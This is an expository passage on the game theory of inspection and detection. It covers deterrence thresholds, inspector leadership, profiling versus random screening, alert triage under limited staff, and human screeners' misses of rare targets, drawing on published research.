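When an alarm is false, the inspector loses e and the operator loses h. When an alarm is justified, the operator loses b, which is more than h, and the inspector loses a, which is less than 1. The inspector loses something even after discovering a diversion because the safeguards failed to prevent it.

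Write α for the false alarm probability and β for the miss probability. An honest operator expects to lose h · α. One who diverts material gains 1 with probability β and loses b with probability 1 − β. He is indifferent when

β = (b − h · α) / (1 + b).

This is a gently falling straight line on a graph with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. The operator prefers to be honest below the line and to divert above it. The line slopes down because false alarms punish an honest operator, which makes honesty less attractive. The effect is usually small. If the operator in the running example lost 1 from a justified alarm and 0.5 from a false one, the detection probability needed to deter him would rise from 50% to about 50.6% at a cut-off of 2.00.

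The problem becomes serious when a false alarm harms the operator as much as a justified one. Avenhaus and Zamir show that the game then has a second equilibrium, called open conflict, where the operator always diverts material and the inspector always raises an alarm. The operator has no reason to be honest, since he will be punished either way.

The inspector's best test limits her to points on a convex curve, which is the ROC curve turned upside down. (Avenhaus's 2004 article prints the opposite sign for the curvature. That must be a slip, because it would make the test worse than guessing, which the article rules out.) In equilibrium, she chooses the point where the curve crosses the indifference line.

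Avenhaus and Zamir find the equilibrium by splitting the game in two. In the first part, α is fixed and the operator has already decided to divert a given total over several accounting periods. He chooses how much to take in each period, and the inspector chooses a test. This part is zero-sum because he wants the lowest detection probability and she wants the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, her best test adds up the differences from all the periods and ignores the stocktaking in between. With two periods and equally precise measurements, his best plan is to take half in each.

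The second part of the game fixes α and the probability q that the operator diverts. The indifference line determines α. The inspector must also have no reason to move away from that α, and this determines q:

(1 − q)/q = (1 − a)/e × (slope of the ROC curve at α).

The slope of the ROC curve is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so this formula is the Bayes rule for detection, solved for the prior attack rate. Usually the defender uses the rule to calculate a threshold from an attack rate. Here the operator's incentives determine the threshold, and the formula gives the attack rate at which the inspector has no reason to change it.

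The split is useful because specialists can choose the test without knowing what a state would gain from stolen plutonium. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada makes a similar distinction between technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, and the political ones needed to study deterrence. The split also provides a reason for choosing one false alarm limit over another, which the Neyman–Pearson rule did not.

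Avenhaus and Zamir also used numerical methods to solve a two-period version in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon a diversion halfway. As with the fare dodgers, the inspector's losses determined how often the other side cheated. When the inspector's loss from an alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of diversion rose from 6% to 84%, but the false alarm probability stayed at about 15–16% and the miss probability at 46%.

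Heavier penalties made diversion less likely but undetected diversion more likely. When the operator's loss from a justified alarm rose from 0.4 to 6, the probability of diversion fell from 86% to 41%. But the inspector could now relax her test, so the probability of missing a diversion rose from 12% to 84%. The overall probability of an undetected diversion therefore rose from 11% to 38%, then fell to 35% at the heaviest penalty. These diversion rates are far higher than in practice, where, according to *Inspector Leadership* (1996), inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

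### The running example as a game

The adversary in the running example gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one, so his expected payoff is 1 − 2 · P_D. He prefers not to attack when P_D is above 1/2. This is the deterrence condition. If he gains G from an undetected attack and loses L from a detected one, it becomes

P_D > G / (G + L).

The detector catches exactly half of all attacks at a cut-off of 2.00. The adversary wants to attack at any higher cut-off and doesn't at any lower one, so if neither side commits to a strategy in advance, the equilibrium cut-off must be 2.00.

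The defender must also have no reason to move the cut-off from 2.00, so it must be the Bayes cut-off for the actual attack rate. The likelihood ratio at a score of 2 is e², or about 7.39. Setting (1 − p)/(100p) = 7.39 gives p = 1/740. If attacks were rarer, she would raise the cut-off and attacking would become profitable. If they were more common, she would lower it and attackers would lose on average. Her expected loss is about 0.09 per event, with 0.023 from false alarms and 0.068 from attacks.

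At an attack rate of 1/740, an adversary is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The rate can equally well describe a population in which some adversaries attack and others don't, so no single adversary has to aim for it.

The next table shows how the equilibrium changes with the adversary's loss from being caught. The last column gives the defender's loss if she can commit to a cut-off just low enough to deter him.

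| Adversary's loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Cut-off | Attack rate without commitment | Defender's loss per event without commitment | Defender's loss per event with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 1.33 | 1 in 193 | 0.22 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 1 in 740 | 0.090 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.67 | 1 in 2,850 | 0.030 | 0.0037 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.28 | 1 in 9,590 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |

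In the check-or-pass game, the attack rate depended only on the defender's losses. Here it depends on the adversary's penalty too, because the penalty determines where on the ROC curve the two sides settle.

In the last row, an adversary who would lose 9 if caught attacks about once in 9,590 events, which is close to the defender's prior of 1/10,000. Her estimate could therefore match her records for years even though the adversary is responding to incentives. If she then raised the cut-off because she trusted that estimate, the attack rate would jump.

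The equilibrium attack rate of 1/740 exists only if the adversary can attack that often. If he has an opening in only one event in 1,000, as in the earlier exposure calculation, he takes every opening. The defender's best reply is then the cut-off of 2.15 from the interval rule, at which she loses 0.072 per event. She would lose less if she set the cut-off low enough to deter him, but as long as she takes his attacks as given, a lower cut-off appears to increase her loss.

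### Announcing the rule first

If the defender instead announces a cut-off of 1.99 and cannot go back on it, the detector catches 50.4% of attacks. The adversary would lose slightly on average by attacking, so she stays away. The defender's only loss is then from false alarms, at about 0.023 per event. That is a quarter of her loss in the equilibrium at 1/740, although the cut-off is almost the same.

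This is inspector leadership, which the mathematician Michael Maschler introduced in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who commits to a "roulette wheel" or similar device, which decides whether to inspect with a probability that the other side can verify. The best probability to announce is the equilibrium one, at which the inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating. Von Stengel explains that the inspected party still complies in any stable outcome. If he didn't, the inspector could make compliance the better choice by raising the probability slightly. A practical inspector would choose a slightly stricter rule, as Avenhaus and Zamir recommend, so that the inspected party prefers to comply.

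The same reasoning holds when alarms can be false. In Avenhaus and Okada's *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), the inspector announces her whole test procedure before the game starts. If the timing of detection doesn't matter, the best false alarm probability is again the one at which the curve for the best test crosses the indifference line, and the inspected party then behaves legally.

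Close to that point, small changes in the cut-off have large effects on the defender's loss. If the adversary has an opening in one event in 1,000, committing to a cut-off of 2.01 leaves her with a loss of 0.073 per event, compared with 0.023 for a cut-off of 1.99. It therefore makes sense to allow a margin for error. A cut-off of 1.90 raises her loss only to 0.029 and would still deter an adversary whose gain was up to 17% larger than his loss.

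In the running example, commitment is worthwhile only if the adversary can attack in more than about 1 event in 3,900. Otherwise, the defender does better to use the Bayes cut-off and tolerate the attacks than to accept the false alarms needed to deter them.

The Munich transport company wouldn't gain from commitment either. If it committed to checking 5% of passengers and everyone paid, it would take in €3 per passenger and spend 7.5 cents on checks, leaving €2.925. It also ends up with €2.925 in the equilibrium where 2.5% of passengers dodge, because the fines make up for the missing fares. Financially, a detected dodger is as good for the company as an honest passenger. Commitment helps when the defender would rather have no attack than a detected one, or when some attacks succeed and do damage she can't recover.

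Treaty officials have objected that game theorists always assume a state might cheat, even after it has ratified the agreement. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Why successful deterrence looks wasteful

With the committed cut-off of 1.99, a million events produce about 23,300 alarms, all of them false. The defender knows this in advance because she chose the cut-off to make attacking unprofitable. Ignoring the alarms therefore seems sensible, but if the adversary expects her to ignore them, he will attack.

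Avenhaus and Zamir show that if the inspector cannot commit to an alarm rate in advance, no equilibrium exists in which the operator is certain to be honest. If the operator were certain to be honest, the inspector's best reply would be never to raise an alarm, and he could then divert material safely. An inspector who cannot commit must therefore accept some violations, because without them her alarms would not be worth answering.

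A defender can raise her cut-off too far to deter attacks just by updating her estimate of the attack rate in the ordinary way. Suppose she has recorded 100 attacks in 70,000 events, or 1 in 700. The Bayes cut-off for that rate is 1.97, which is low enough to deter the attacker, so he stops. After 4,000 events without an attack, her estimate has fallen to 1/740 and the cut-off has risen to 2.00. A few more such events make attacking profitable, and he attacks until her estimate rises and the cut-off deters him again. If he has enough opportunities, the long-run attack rate stays near 1/740 and she loses about 0.09 per event, as in the equilibrium without commitment.

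In this example, the defender would have done better if she had never looked at her records again. With a fixed estimate of 1/700, she would have kept the cut-off at 1.97 and lost only 0.024 per event. This may help explain a finding in *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004), which compared firms that set their fraud detectors using a fixed fraud rate with firms that used game theory. Game theory led to lower costs under most circumstances, because the other firms often set their detectors too strictly or too loosely. But when the two settings were close enough, the firms with a fixed rate did as well as or better than firms in a game where both sides moved at once. In the running example, a fixed estimate helps because it commits the defender to a cut-off, even if she doesn't intend it to. But the estimate has to be too high rather than too low. A fixed estimate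 of 1/800 gives a cut-off of 2.04, and the adversary attacks whenever he can.

The Munich treasurer's complaint is another example. He judged the inspectors by the fines they collected, but inspectors who deterred every dodger would have collected none.

### Making the rule binding

A mandate takes the decision away from the person who would be tempted to relax. If a law or treaty requires staff to follow up every alarm above a fixed threshold, the manager can't stop them just because the last thousand alarms were false. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems announce their procedures to the parties they inspect. Avenhaus and Krieger quote one aim of the international inspectors, which is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". With deterrence as the official aim, a year without a discovered violation doesn't by itself count against the inspectors,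 but it doesn't prove that they are succeeding either, since a useless test would produce the same record.

Publishing the rule lets outsiders notice when the defender departs from it, but only if they can check what she does. The roulette wheel in von Stengel's account meets this requirement because the other side can verify the odds. In the running example, outsiders could count investigations. The defender investigates about 23,300 harmless events in a million at a cut-off of 1.99 and about 479 at 3.30, so a return to the old cut-off would be hard to hide from anyone who could see the investigators at work.

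A separate budget lowers the cost of each false alarm to the person who decides whether to answer it. If the investigators are already on the payroll and can't be given other work, one more investigation costs almost nothing. Suppose a manager goes back to believing that 1 event in 10,000 is an attack. She will still choose a cut-off of 2.00 if a false alarm costs her less than about 0.074, instead of the full cost of 1. This protection weakens as her estimate falls. At an estimate of 1 in a million, the cost would have to be below 0.0007. The protection also depends on keeping the budget, and when cuts are next considered, someone will point out that the investigators haven't found anything. Yim (2009) studies budgets of this kind in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*.

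The defender may also keep to the rule because she expects to need it later. If she stops answering alarms altogether, she saves 0.023 per event until the adversary notices. If he then attacks in one event in 1,000, she loses 0.1 per event until she has restored her reputation. Stopping benefits her only if he takes more than about three times as long to notice as she takes to recover. She therefore has little to gain from breaking her own rule when opponents watch her closely, though she may be tempted if they check only every few years.

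The defender can also change the other terms in the deterrence condition. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* models an advertising network that chooses how strictly to set its fraud detector and how much to pay the websites that carry its ads. In the running example, halving the adversary's gain from a successful attack would lower the required detection probability from 1/2 to 1/3. The defender could then raise the cut-off to about 2.43 and would have about a third as many false alarms.

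### Attackers the rule may not deter

Some attackers don't care whether anyone catches them, and others attack because they misjudge the odds. The defender still has to detect these people. In the running example, a rule designed for deterrence makes little difference to how well she does so, although the usual objection is that such a rule neglects them. The earlier mixture had 9 indiscriminate attacks per 100,000 events and watchful adversaries who could attack in another 100. At the interval rule's cut-off of 2.11, the watchful adversaries still profit from attacking, and the defender loses 0.077 per event. If she commits to a cut-off of 1.99, she deters them and loses 0.028, including the damage from the indiscriminate attacks. If nothing could deter the watchful adversaries, her loss at 1.99 would also be about 0.077, so trying to deter them would have added almost nothing to her loss.

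This works well because the two cut-offs are close together. If the only threat were 9 undeterrable attackers per 100,000 events, she would do better with the Bayes cut-off of 3.36, at which she loses less than 0.009 per event.

An attacker responds to the detection probability he believes in, even if it is wrong. If he thinks the detector catches 30% of attacks, he will attack as readily at a cut-off of 1.99 as at 2.50. Lowering the cut-off won't deter him if he never hears about it. Publicity or a few well-known arrests might correct his belief, although a defender who deters everyone else will make few arrests.

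A more basic difficulty, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge, is that the game-theoretic method requires figures for what each user gains and loses. These are hard to estimate, whereas a fraud rate is easier to obtain. In *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) reply that ordinary decision analysis can often deal with strategic opponents just as well, and prove that the two methods are equivalent in certain settings.

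The running example suggests how a defender might proceed without knowing the adversary's exact payoffs. In the earlier variation, one event in 5,000 gives the adversary an opening, and the defender thinks his loss if caught is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. For each cut-off, she can calculate the chance that attacking is worthwhile for him, then add the expected loss from attacks to the loss from false alarms.

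| Cut-off | Attacks caught | Share of openings he takes | Defender's loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 9.6% | 47% | 0.0089 |
| 2.85 | 20% | 20% | 0.0054 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 5% | 0.023 |

The best cut-off is about 2.85, which deters the attacker in most cases but not all. Losses no longer drop suddenly at the deterrence point, because the defender no longer knows where that point is. When she knew the attacker's payoffs, the obvious aim was to deter nearly everyone. Doing so now leads to four times the losses of deterring most.

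Averaging over payoffs assumes that the defender at least knows which outcomes the adversary dislikes. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes a country that may have built a nuclear bomb and an enemy able to destroy its facilities. The country may want to deter an attack, but if it has no bomb, it may want to provoke one, which is easier when the enemy is quicker to strike. Applying the deterrence condition to such an opponent would encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent, because the opponent gains from an alarm, especially a false one.

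Finally, leadership works only if the adversary can observe the rule. If he can't, he will assume that the defender does whatever suits her at the time, and both sides return to the equilibrium without commitment. The defender must still keep secret which events she will check, as with the watchdog. Regular fare dodgers in Munich knew the average control rate but faced a much lower one, because they could spot the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný propose that defenders randomise over several detector settings instead of one fixed threshold. Randomising would only add false alarms in the running example, because the adversary has no control over his score and a mixture of two points on the ROC curve lies below the curve.

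## Sharing limited checks among groups and alarms

The rules so far are the same for every event and depend on someone investigating every alarm. Few defenders have enough staff for that. An airport can closely search only a small share of its passengers, and a network team can investigate only a small share of its alerts. If the defender checks only where the prior probability of attack is highest, an adversary who knows this can send someone she considers harmless, or attack in a way that sets off only the alarms she ignores.

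### Why strong profiling wastes checks

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, showed that concentrating checks on the most suspicious people can be inefficient even when nobody reacts to the policy. His model has N people, one of whom is a wrongdoer. The authorities know each person's true probability of being the wrongdoer, p_i for person i, and a check on the wrongdoer always exposes him. But they keep no record of whom they have already cleared, as at a public checkpoint, so every check falls on person i with the same probability, q_i.

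If person i is the wrongdoer, it takes 1/q_i checks on average to find him. The average over everyone he might be is

Σ p_i / q_i.

Press defines strong profiling as checking the most suspicious people at least in proportion to their priors. If q_i = p_i, every term in the sum is 1, so the search takes N checks on average. If the checks are purely random, q_i is 1/N and the search also takes N checks on average. Accurate priors don't speed up the search here because the authorities keep checking the same few suspicious people, nearly all of them innocent.

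The sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. The Graduate Descent blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* gives the full derivation. Roughly, checking person i a little more shortens the search at a rate of p_i/q_i², and the best policy makes this rate the same for everyone. In Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*, for example, someone nine times as likely as others to be a terrorist should be checked only three times as often.

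Suppose 100 of 1,000 travellers belong to a high-prior group, and each member is nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer as any traveller outside it. The wrongdoer is then equally likely to be inside or outside the group.

| How the authorities choose | Share of checks on the high-prior group | Average number of checks to find the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the prior | 50% | 1,000 |
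| In proportion to its square root | 25% | 800 |

If the authorities kept a record of whom they had cleared, they could go through the list once, starting with the high-prior group, and would need only about 300 checks on average.

Checks can also fail. If a check on person i exposes the wrongdoer with probability s_i, the best q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i/s_i, so people whose guilt is harder to detect get more checks. If searches worked half as well on the low-prior group, members of the high-prior group would be checked 2.1 times as often as other travellers, instead of three times as often.

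Press's result fits a wrongdoer whom a check would expose on any day, such as a fugitive. In that case, checking an innocent person again after clearing him is pointless. But a bomber carries his bomb only once, so a clean search last month is little evidence that he has no bomb today. If the defender can check 100 of the 1,000 travellers on the day of the attack, he catches the bomber half the time by checking the whole high-prior group, one time in six by using the square-root rule, and one time in ten by checking at random. Strong profiling therefore works best against a bomber who makes one trip and knows nothing about the profile.

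### Finding out who gets through

The bomber may be able to learn about the profile, though. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, studied the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which American airports had used since 1999. It compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged those with the highest scores on each flight for a closer search, along with a few others chosen at random. Passengers could tell when they had been picked for a search. A terrorist cell could therefore send its members on ordinary flights carrying nothing prohibited, drop anyone the system flagged, and give the attack to someone the system had repeatedly let through.

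Chakrabarti and Strauss compare this system with random selection, assuming that staff can closely search 8% of passengers. They set the chance of catching an armed attacker at 75% for a close search and 25% for ordinary screening, and admit that these figures are arbitrary. If staff choose all 8% at random, they catch 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers. If they use the profile to choose 6% and choose the other 2% at random, an attacker who never fits the profile has only a 2% chance of a close search, and staff catch him 26% of the time. Using the profile works better than choosing everyone at random only if it flags the attacker more than 6% of the time.

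They then simulated how many test flights the cell would need, running 7,000 attacks for each number of flights and each assumption about the scores. Terrorists scored 50 on average and other passengers 30 in one version, and 70 and 20 in another. The quality of the profile made little difference. CAPS did worse than random selection once the cell required four flights without a flag, and the profile was useless after six.

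The simulated cell never runs out of recruits and loses nothing when the system flags one. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) doubt that real groups are so large, or that the system flags each member independently of the others. The number of recruits matters most when the profile is good. A profile that flags 90% of terrorists has a 59% chance of flagging every member of a five-person cell, but one that flags 60% has only an 8% chance.

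Martonosi and Barnett also argue that probing can deter an attacker. Their example is a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The system has a 60% chance of selecting him for a closer search, which would stop him 85% of the time. Otherwise, he faces basic screening, which would stop him 20% of the time. Without a test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a test flight and the system selects him, he gives up. If it doesn't select him, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

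This result depends on the terrorist having no partner. With the same figures, if a second member takes a test flight and the system flags each person independently, the chance that it lets at least one of them through is 64%. The chance of a successful attack then rises to 51%, which is higher than without any probing.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 don't settle the argument. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a Newsweek report that the hijackers had flown the same routes beforehand to check that they raised no suspicion. The profiling system still flagged six of the nineteen, and three more were selected because of problems with their travel documents. All nine were allowed to board. According to Martonosi and Barnett, a better profile would not have helped, because the closer search did not look for box cutters.

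Both papers favour improving the basic screening that everyone goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising its success rate from 25% to 40% increases the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29% to 43%. This is a much larger difference than the three points between random selection and a defeated profile. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, the chance of stopping an attacker is approximately

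p₁ + C · (p₂ − p₁),

where C is the chance that the profile selects him, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of basic and closer screening. If both kinds of screening improve by one point, so does the total. A one-point improvement in the profile adds only a fraction of a point. With their guesses for the inputs, a five-point improvement at the checkpoint reduces the chance of a successful attack by ten points, from 52% to 42%, because some terrorists also give up.

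### Making every group an equally poor choice

A defender can use a profile without exempting anyone from checks. Suppose she can check 10% of travellers, and 10% of travellers belong to a high-prior group from which the adversary can easily recruit. Recruiting anyone else lowers his payoff by 0.2. As in the running example, he gains 1 if he gets through and loses 1 if she catches him, and here a check always finds the weapon.

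Write h for the share of the high-prior group that she checks and l for the share of everyone else. The two groups are equally good for the adversary when

1 − 2h = 1 − 2l − 0.2,

so h must be 10 points higher than l. Her staff limit requires 0.1h + 0.9l = 0.1. Together, these give h = 19% and l = 9%.

| Share of high-prior group checked | Share of others checked | Adversary's payoff from using the high-prior group | Adversary's payoff from recruiting elsewhere |
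|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 19% | 9% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If she checks only the high-prior group, he can use the other 90% of travellers and get 0.80. If she checks purely at random, he can get the same 0.80 by using the high-prior group. The mixed policy limits him to 0.62.

In this calculation, the extra checks on the high-prior group depend on how much the adversary loses by avoiding it, not on the size of the prior. If recruiting elsewhere reduced his payoff by 0.5, she should check 32.5% of the group and 7.5% of other travellers. If it didn't reduce his payoff, she should check everyone at the same rate, however much more suspicious one group looked. A prior based on past attackers is a poor guide to this loss, since it may reflect only whom the adversary found convenient to send last time.

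At exactly 19% and 9%, the adversary does equally well in either group, but the defender is twice as likely to catch him in the high-prior group. She can make him prefer that group by checking slightly less of it. At 18% and 9.1%, he does better in the high-prior group, and she catches him 18% of the time, compared with 10% under random checks.

None of these policies deters him. To make attacking unprofitable, she would have to check 50% of the high-prior group and 40% of the rest, or 41% of all travellers. If he lost 9 when caught, checking 10% of the high-prior group and 8% of the rest would be enough, which is within her limit.

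*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) solves the general problem of an inspector dividing a limited budget among several sites. When the budget is too small to deter violations and no site has a tight limit of its own, every site where the violator might act gives him the same payoff. Sites worth less to him than that payoff get no checks.

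Deutsch and colleagues also find that a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. Suppose a smuggler gains 1 at the main gate and 0.8 at the side gate, and loses 2 if the inspector checks him. If she can check less than 10% of smuggling attempts, she puts all her checks at the main gate, and he still goes there. Once she can check slightly more than 10%, the two gates are equally attractive to him. If catching him is worth the same to her at either gate, he splits his attempts evenly between them in equilibrium. Almost none of her checks are at the side gate, so the share of attempts she catches drops from about 10% to about 5%. However, the paper's measure of her payoff counts only the losses that her checks prevent. If smuggling through the side gate does less harm, she may still be better off overall.

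### More alarms than staff

The defender in the running example faces the same shortage once her detector is in use. At a cut-off of 2.00, 10,000 events a day produce about 228 false alarms, and an attack has a 50% chance of raising an alarm. If her staff can investigate only 50 alarms and choose them at random, they catch an attack about 11% of the time. If they investigate the 50 highest scores, they catch it about 28% of the time, and the effective cut-off rises to about 2.58. An adversary who would stay away if she followed up every alarm expects to gain 0.44 per attack if her staff investigate the highest scores, and 0.78 if they choose at random.

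Real alarms do get lost in this way. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which the detection system raised alarms but staff missed them among the others.

An adversary can also lengthen the queue on purpose. The next table covers the case where he does this by triggering harmless decoy events whose scores follow the same distribution as those of real attacks.

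| Decoys per day | Attacks caught if staff choose 50 alarms at random | Attacks caught if staff choose the 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 28% |
| 200 | 8% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5% |

Investigating the highest scores is still the better policy, but it loses more of its value because the decoys score highly too. Like the repeated manoeuvres on the border, the decoys make the same evidence less informative. If the defender responds by raising the cut-off, she helps the adversary further.

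A sudden flood of decoys would alert the defender that something was wrong. If harmless events are independent, the number of false alarms usually varies by about 15 from day to day, so the 100 extra alarms from 200 decoys would stand out. She wouldn't know which alarm mattered, but she could call in more staff. The adversary could avoid this by adding a few decoys each week, because her staff would come to see the higher number as normal. The defender can also group similar alarms and clear each group with a single investigation. That works against crude decoys, but it gives the adversary a reason to make his real attack look like one of them.

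### Choosing alerts at random, but not evenly

Investigating the highest scores first is the best policy in the running example because the adversary can't control his score. When he can choose where or how to attack, he can work out from a fixed order where nobody will look. Schlenker and colleagues describe a team that investigates alerts only from its most valuable computers. An attacker who learns this can attack the less valuable ones indefinitely.

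Choosing which alarms to investigate at random can reduce the defender's expected loss. For example, headquarters and a branch office each produce 100 alarms a day, and the staff can investigate 100 in total. The defender loses 100 from a missed attack at headquarters and 50 from one at the branch. If the staff always deal with headquarters first, the attacker targets the branch and the defender loses 50. If they split their checks equally, the attacker targets headquarters and succeeds half the time, so the expected loss is again 50. If they investigate a random two-thirds of the alarms from headquarters and a random one-third of those from the branch, the expected loss is about 33 wherever the attacker strikes.

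Schlenker and colleagues developed a larger version of this game in consultation with experts at the United States Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic filtering leaves thousands for human analysts. In the model, the attacker knows the defender's policy and picks a system and a method of attack. Each method has a known chance of producing a high, medium or low alert. Analysts differ in how long they take to investigate each type of alert and how well they recognise each kind of attack. The defender chooses how often to assign each analyst to each category of alert, to minimise the harm from the attacker's best option.

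Finding the best policy is computationally hard, even with one analyst, because analysts work on whole alerts. If an alert takes 40% of a shift, an analyst can complete only two per shift. A calculation that ignores this may assign 2.5 alerts per shift on average, but no mix of actual shifts can average more than two. Schlenker and colleagues add limits to the calculation until the analysts can carry out its answer. If each analyst takes the same time over every type of alert, the problem is easy to solve.

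Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, extend the game over many periods, so that both sides can respond to the alerts waiting to be investigated. The attacker sees these alerts, past investigations and the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender is about to investigate. Both sides begin with simple policies that spread their budgets evenly. The algorithm works out the best random mixture of policies for each side, then trains a neural network to find a better reply to the other side's mixture. It adds the new policies to those each side can choose from and repeats.

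To test the method, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic from a network of ten ordinary desktops and five attackers' laptops. Because the network was small, they multiplied the average number of false alarms by 100, to about 92,000 every half-hour. In one set of tests, the defender could investigate 1,000 of these. They measured her expected loss against an attacker trained to exploit her policy, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

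The new method did about 50% better than dividing the budget equally among alert types, which did much better than following Suricata's own priorities. Those priorities failed because, according to the published counts, the top-priority alert types produced about 48,000 false alarms per half-hour, far more than the defender could investigate. Four of the seven kinds of attack, including port scans, also raised no top-priority alert, so she would never have noticed them.

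A policy that considers which alerts each attack triggers can catch some attacks with few investigations. A port scan produced 320 "bad-unknown" alerts, a type with only about 1,600 false alarms. In the model, investigating any one of an attack's alerts exposes the attack, so investigating ten random alerts of this type would catch a port scan about 84% of the time.

The method also tolerated some wrong assumptions. When the defender overestimated or underestimated how many attacks the adversary could mount, her loss rose by only about 5%. The method still did better than the alternatives against attackers who chose attacks at random or just picked the most damaging ones. But the trained attacker only approximates the best possible one, so a cleverer opponent might do more harm. Tong and colleagues also assume that the defender can learn the normal pattern of false alarms from past logs,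 which an adversary could undermine by slowly flooding the system with decoys. They mention robust statistical methods as a remedy for contaminated logs but do not test them in the intrusion experiment.

Two more recent papers apply similar games to related problems, but neither addresses how analysts should divide their time among alerts. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models with current threat reports to decide which software flaws to fix first, while anticipating the attacker's next move. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers a defender who doesn't know how far an intruder has got towards a critical asset. It criticises an earlier model for assuming that the attacker can't observe the defence.

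### How rare targets affect human screeners

People who examine alarms or X-ray images also have thresholds, and they adjust them to how often they find something. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

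If the detector in the running example used the Bayes rule and both errors were equally bad, the same fall from one in two to one in 100 would raise its miss rate from 16% to 90%. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but the volunteers' thresholds moved in the same direction. A security manager's screeners may therefore have adopted a low prior that she never gave them.

Researchers later disagreed about why people miss rare targets. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that many of the misses were slips. Volunteers who rarely saw a target got used to answering "no" quickly, and they caught most of these mistakes when they could correct their previous answer. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that volunteers searching more complicated images, similar to those at airports, missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. In separate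 experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues concluded that rarity mainly changed the volunteers' threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to tell targets from other objects. Several attempts to change this threshold failed, but short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, worked.

Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the test in 2013 with 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The screeners first searched simulated bags of which at most 5% contained a threat, then a set in which half did, with feedback, and then another set with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the final set than in the earlier bags with few threats, so the set with many threats seems to have helped for at least a short time.

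### Inserting test images

Airports can make targets less rare by inserting fake ones. Threat image projection is software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was a test. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback, and gives managers a record of what screeners miss.

In the running example, only about 13 test images in 10,000 bags would lower a screener's cut-off from 3.30 to 2.00, if she follows the Bayes rule for the targets she sees and considers missing a test as bad as missing an attack. She would then flag 50% of real attacks instead of 9.6%. The tests would continue even if deterrence stopped the attacks, so her cut-off would not drift upwards. But false alarms would rise from about 5 to 228 a day, and her colleagues would have to search the extra bags. If they could open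 only 50 bags, they would catch about 28% of attacks.

The tests must also resemble what an adversary would bring. In 2014, Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed records from a smartphone game about baggage screening and found that players usually missed items that appeared in fewer than about 0.15% of bags, although they often found other prohibited items. If all the test images show guns and knives, screeners may get better at finding those but still miss unfamiliar bombs. An adversary who knows which images the software uses can choose a weapon that isn't among them.

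## Allowing for an attacker who shapes the evidence

An adversary who packs a weapon that the test images don't show changes the evidence his attack produces. In the running example so far, the attacker could choose only whether to attack, and attacks always scored 2 on average. Real attackers can usually make their attacks less visible. A thief can copy a few files instead of the whole database, and a spammer can drop the words that filters look for.

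### Turning down the attack

Suppose the adversary chooses an intensity m between 0 and 2, and the score of his attack has mean m and standard deviation 1. He earns m if the defender misses the attack and nothing if she detects it, whereas earlier he gained 1 or lost 1. A more intense attack now earns him more if she misses it, and he loses nothing if she catches him, so no cut-off deters him completely.

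At a cut-off of t, his expected payoff is m · Φ(t − m), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Raising m increases his payoff if he goes undetected but also makes detection more likely. At a cut-off of 2.00, his expected payoff is highest at an intensity of about 1.67. Compared with an intensity of 2.00, this lowers the detection probability from 50% to 37% and raises his expected payoff from 1.00 to 1.05.

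| Cut-off | Detection at full intensity | His best intensity | Detection at his best intensity | Payoff at full intensity | Payoff at his best intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 9.6% | 2.00 | 9.6% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
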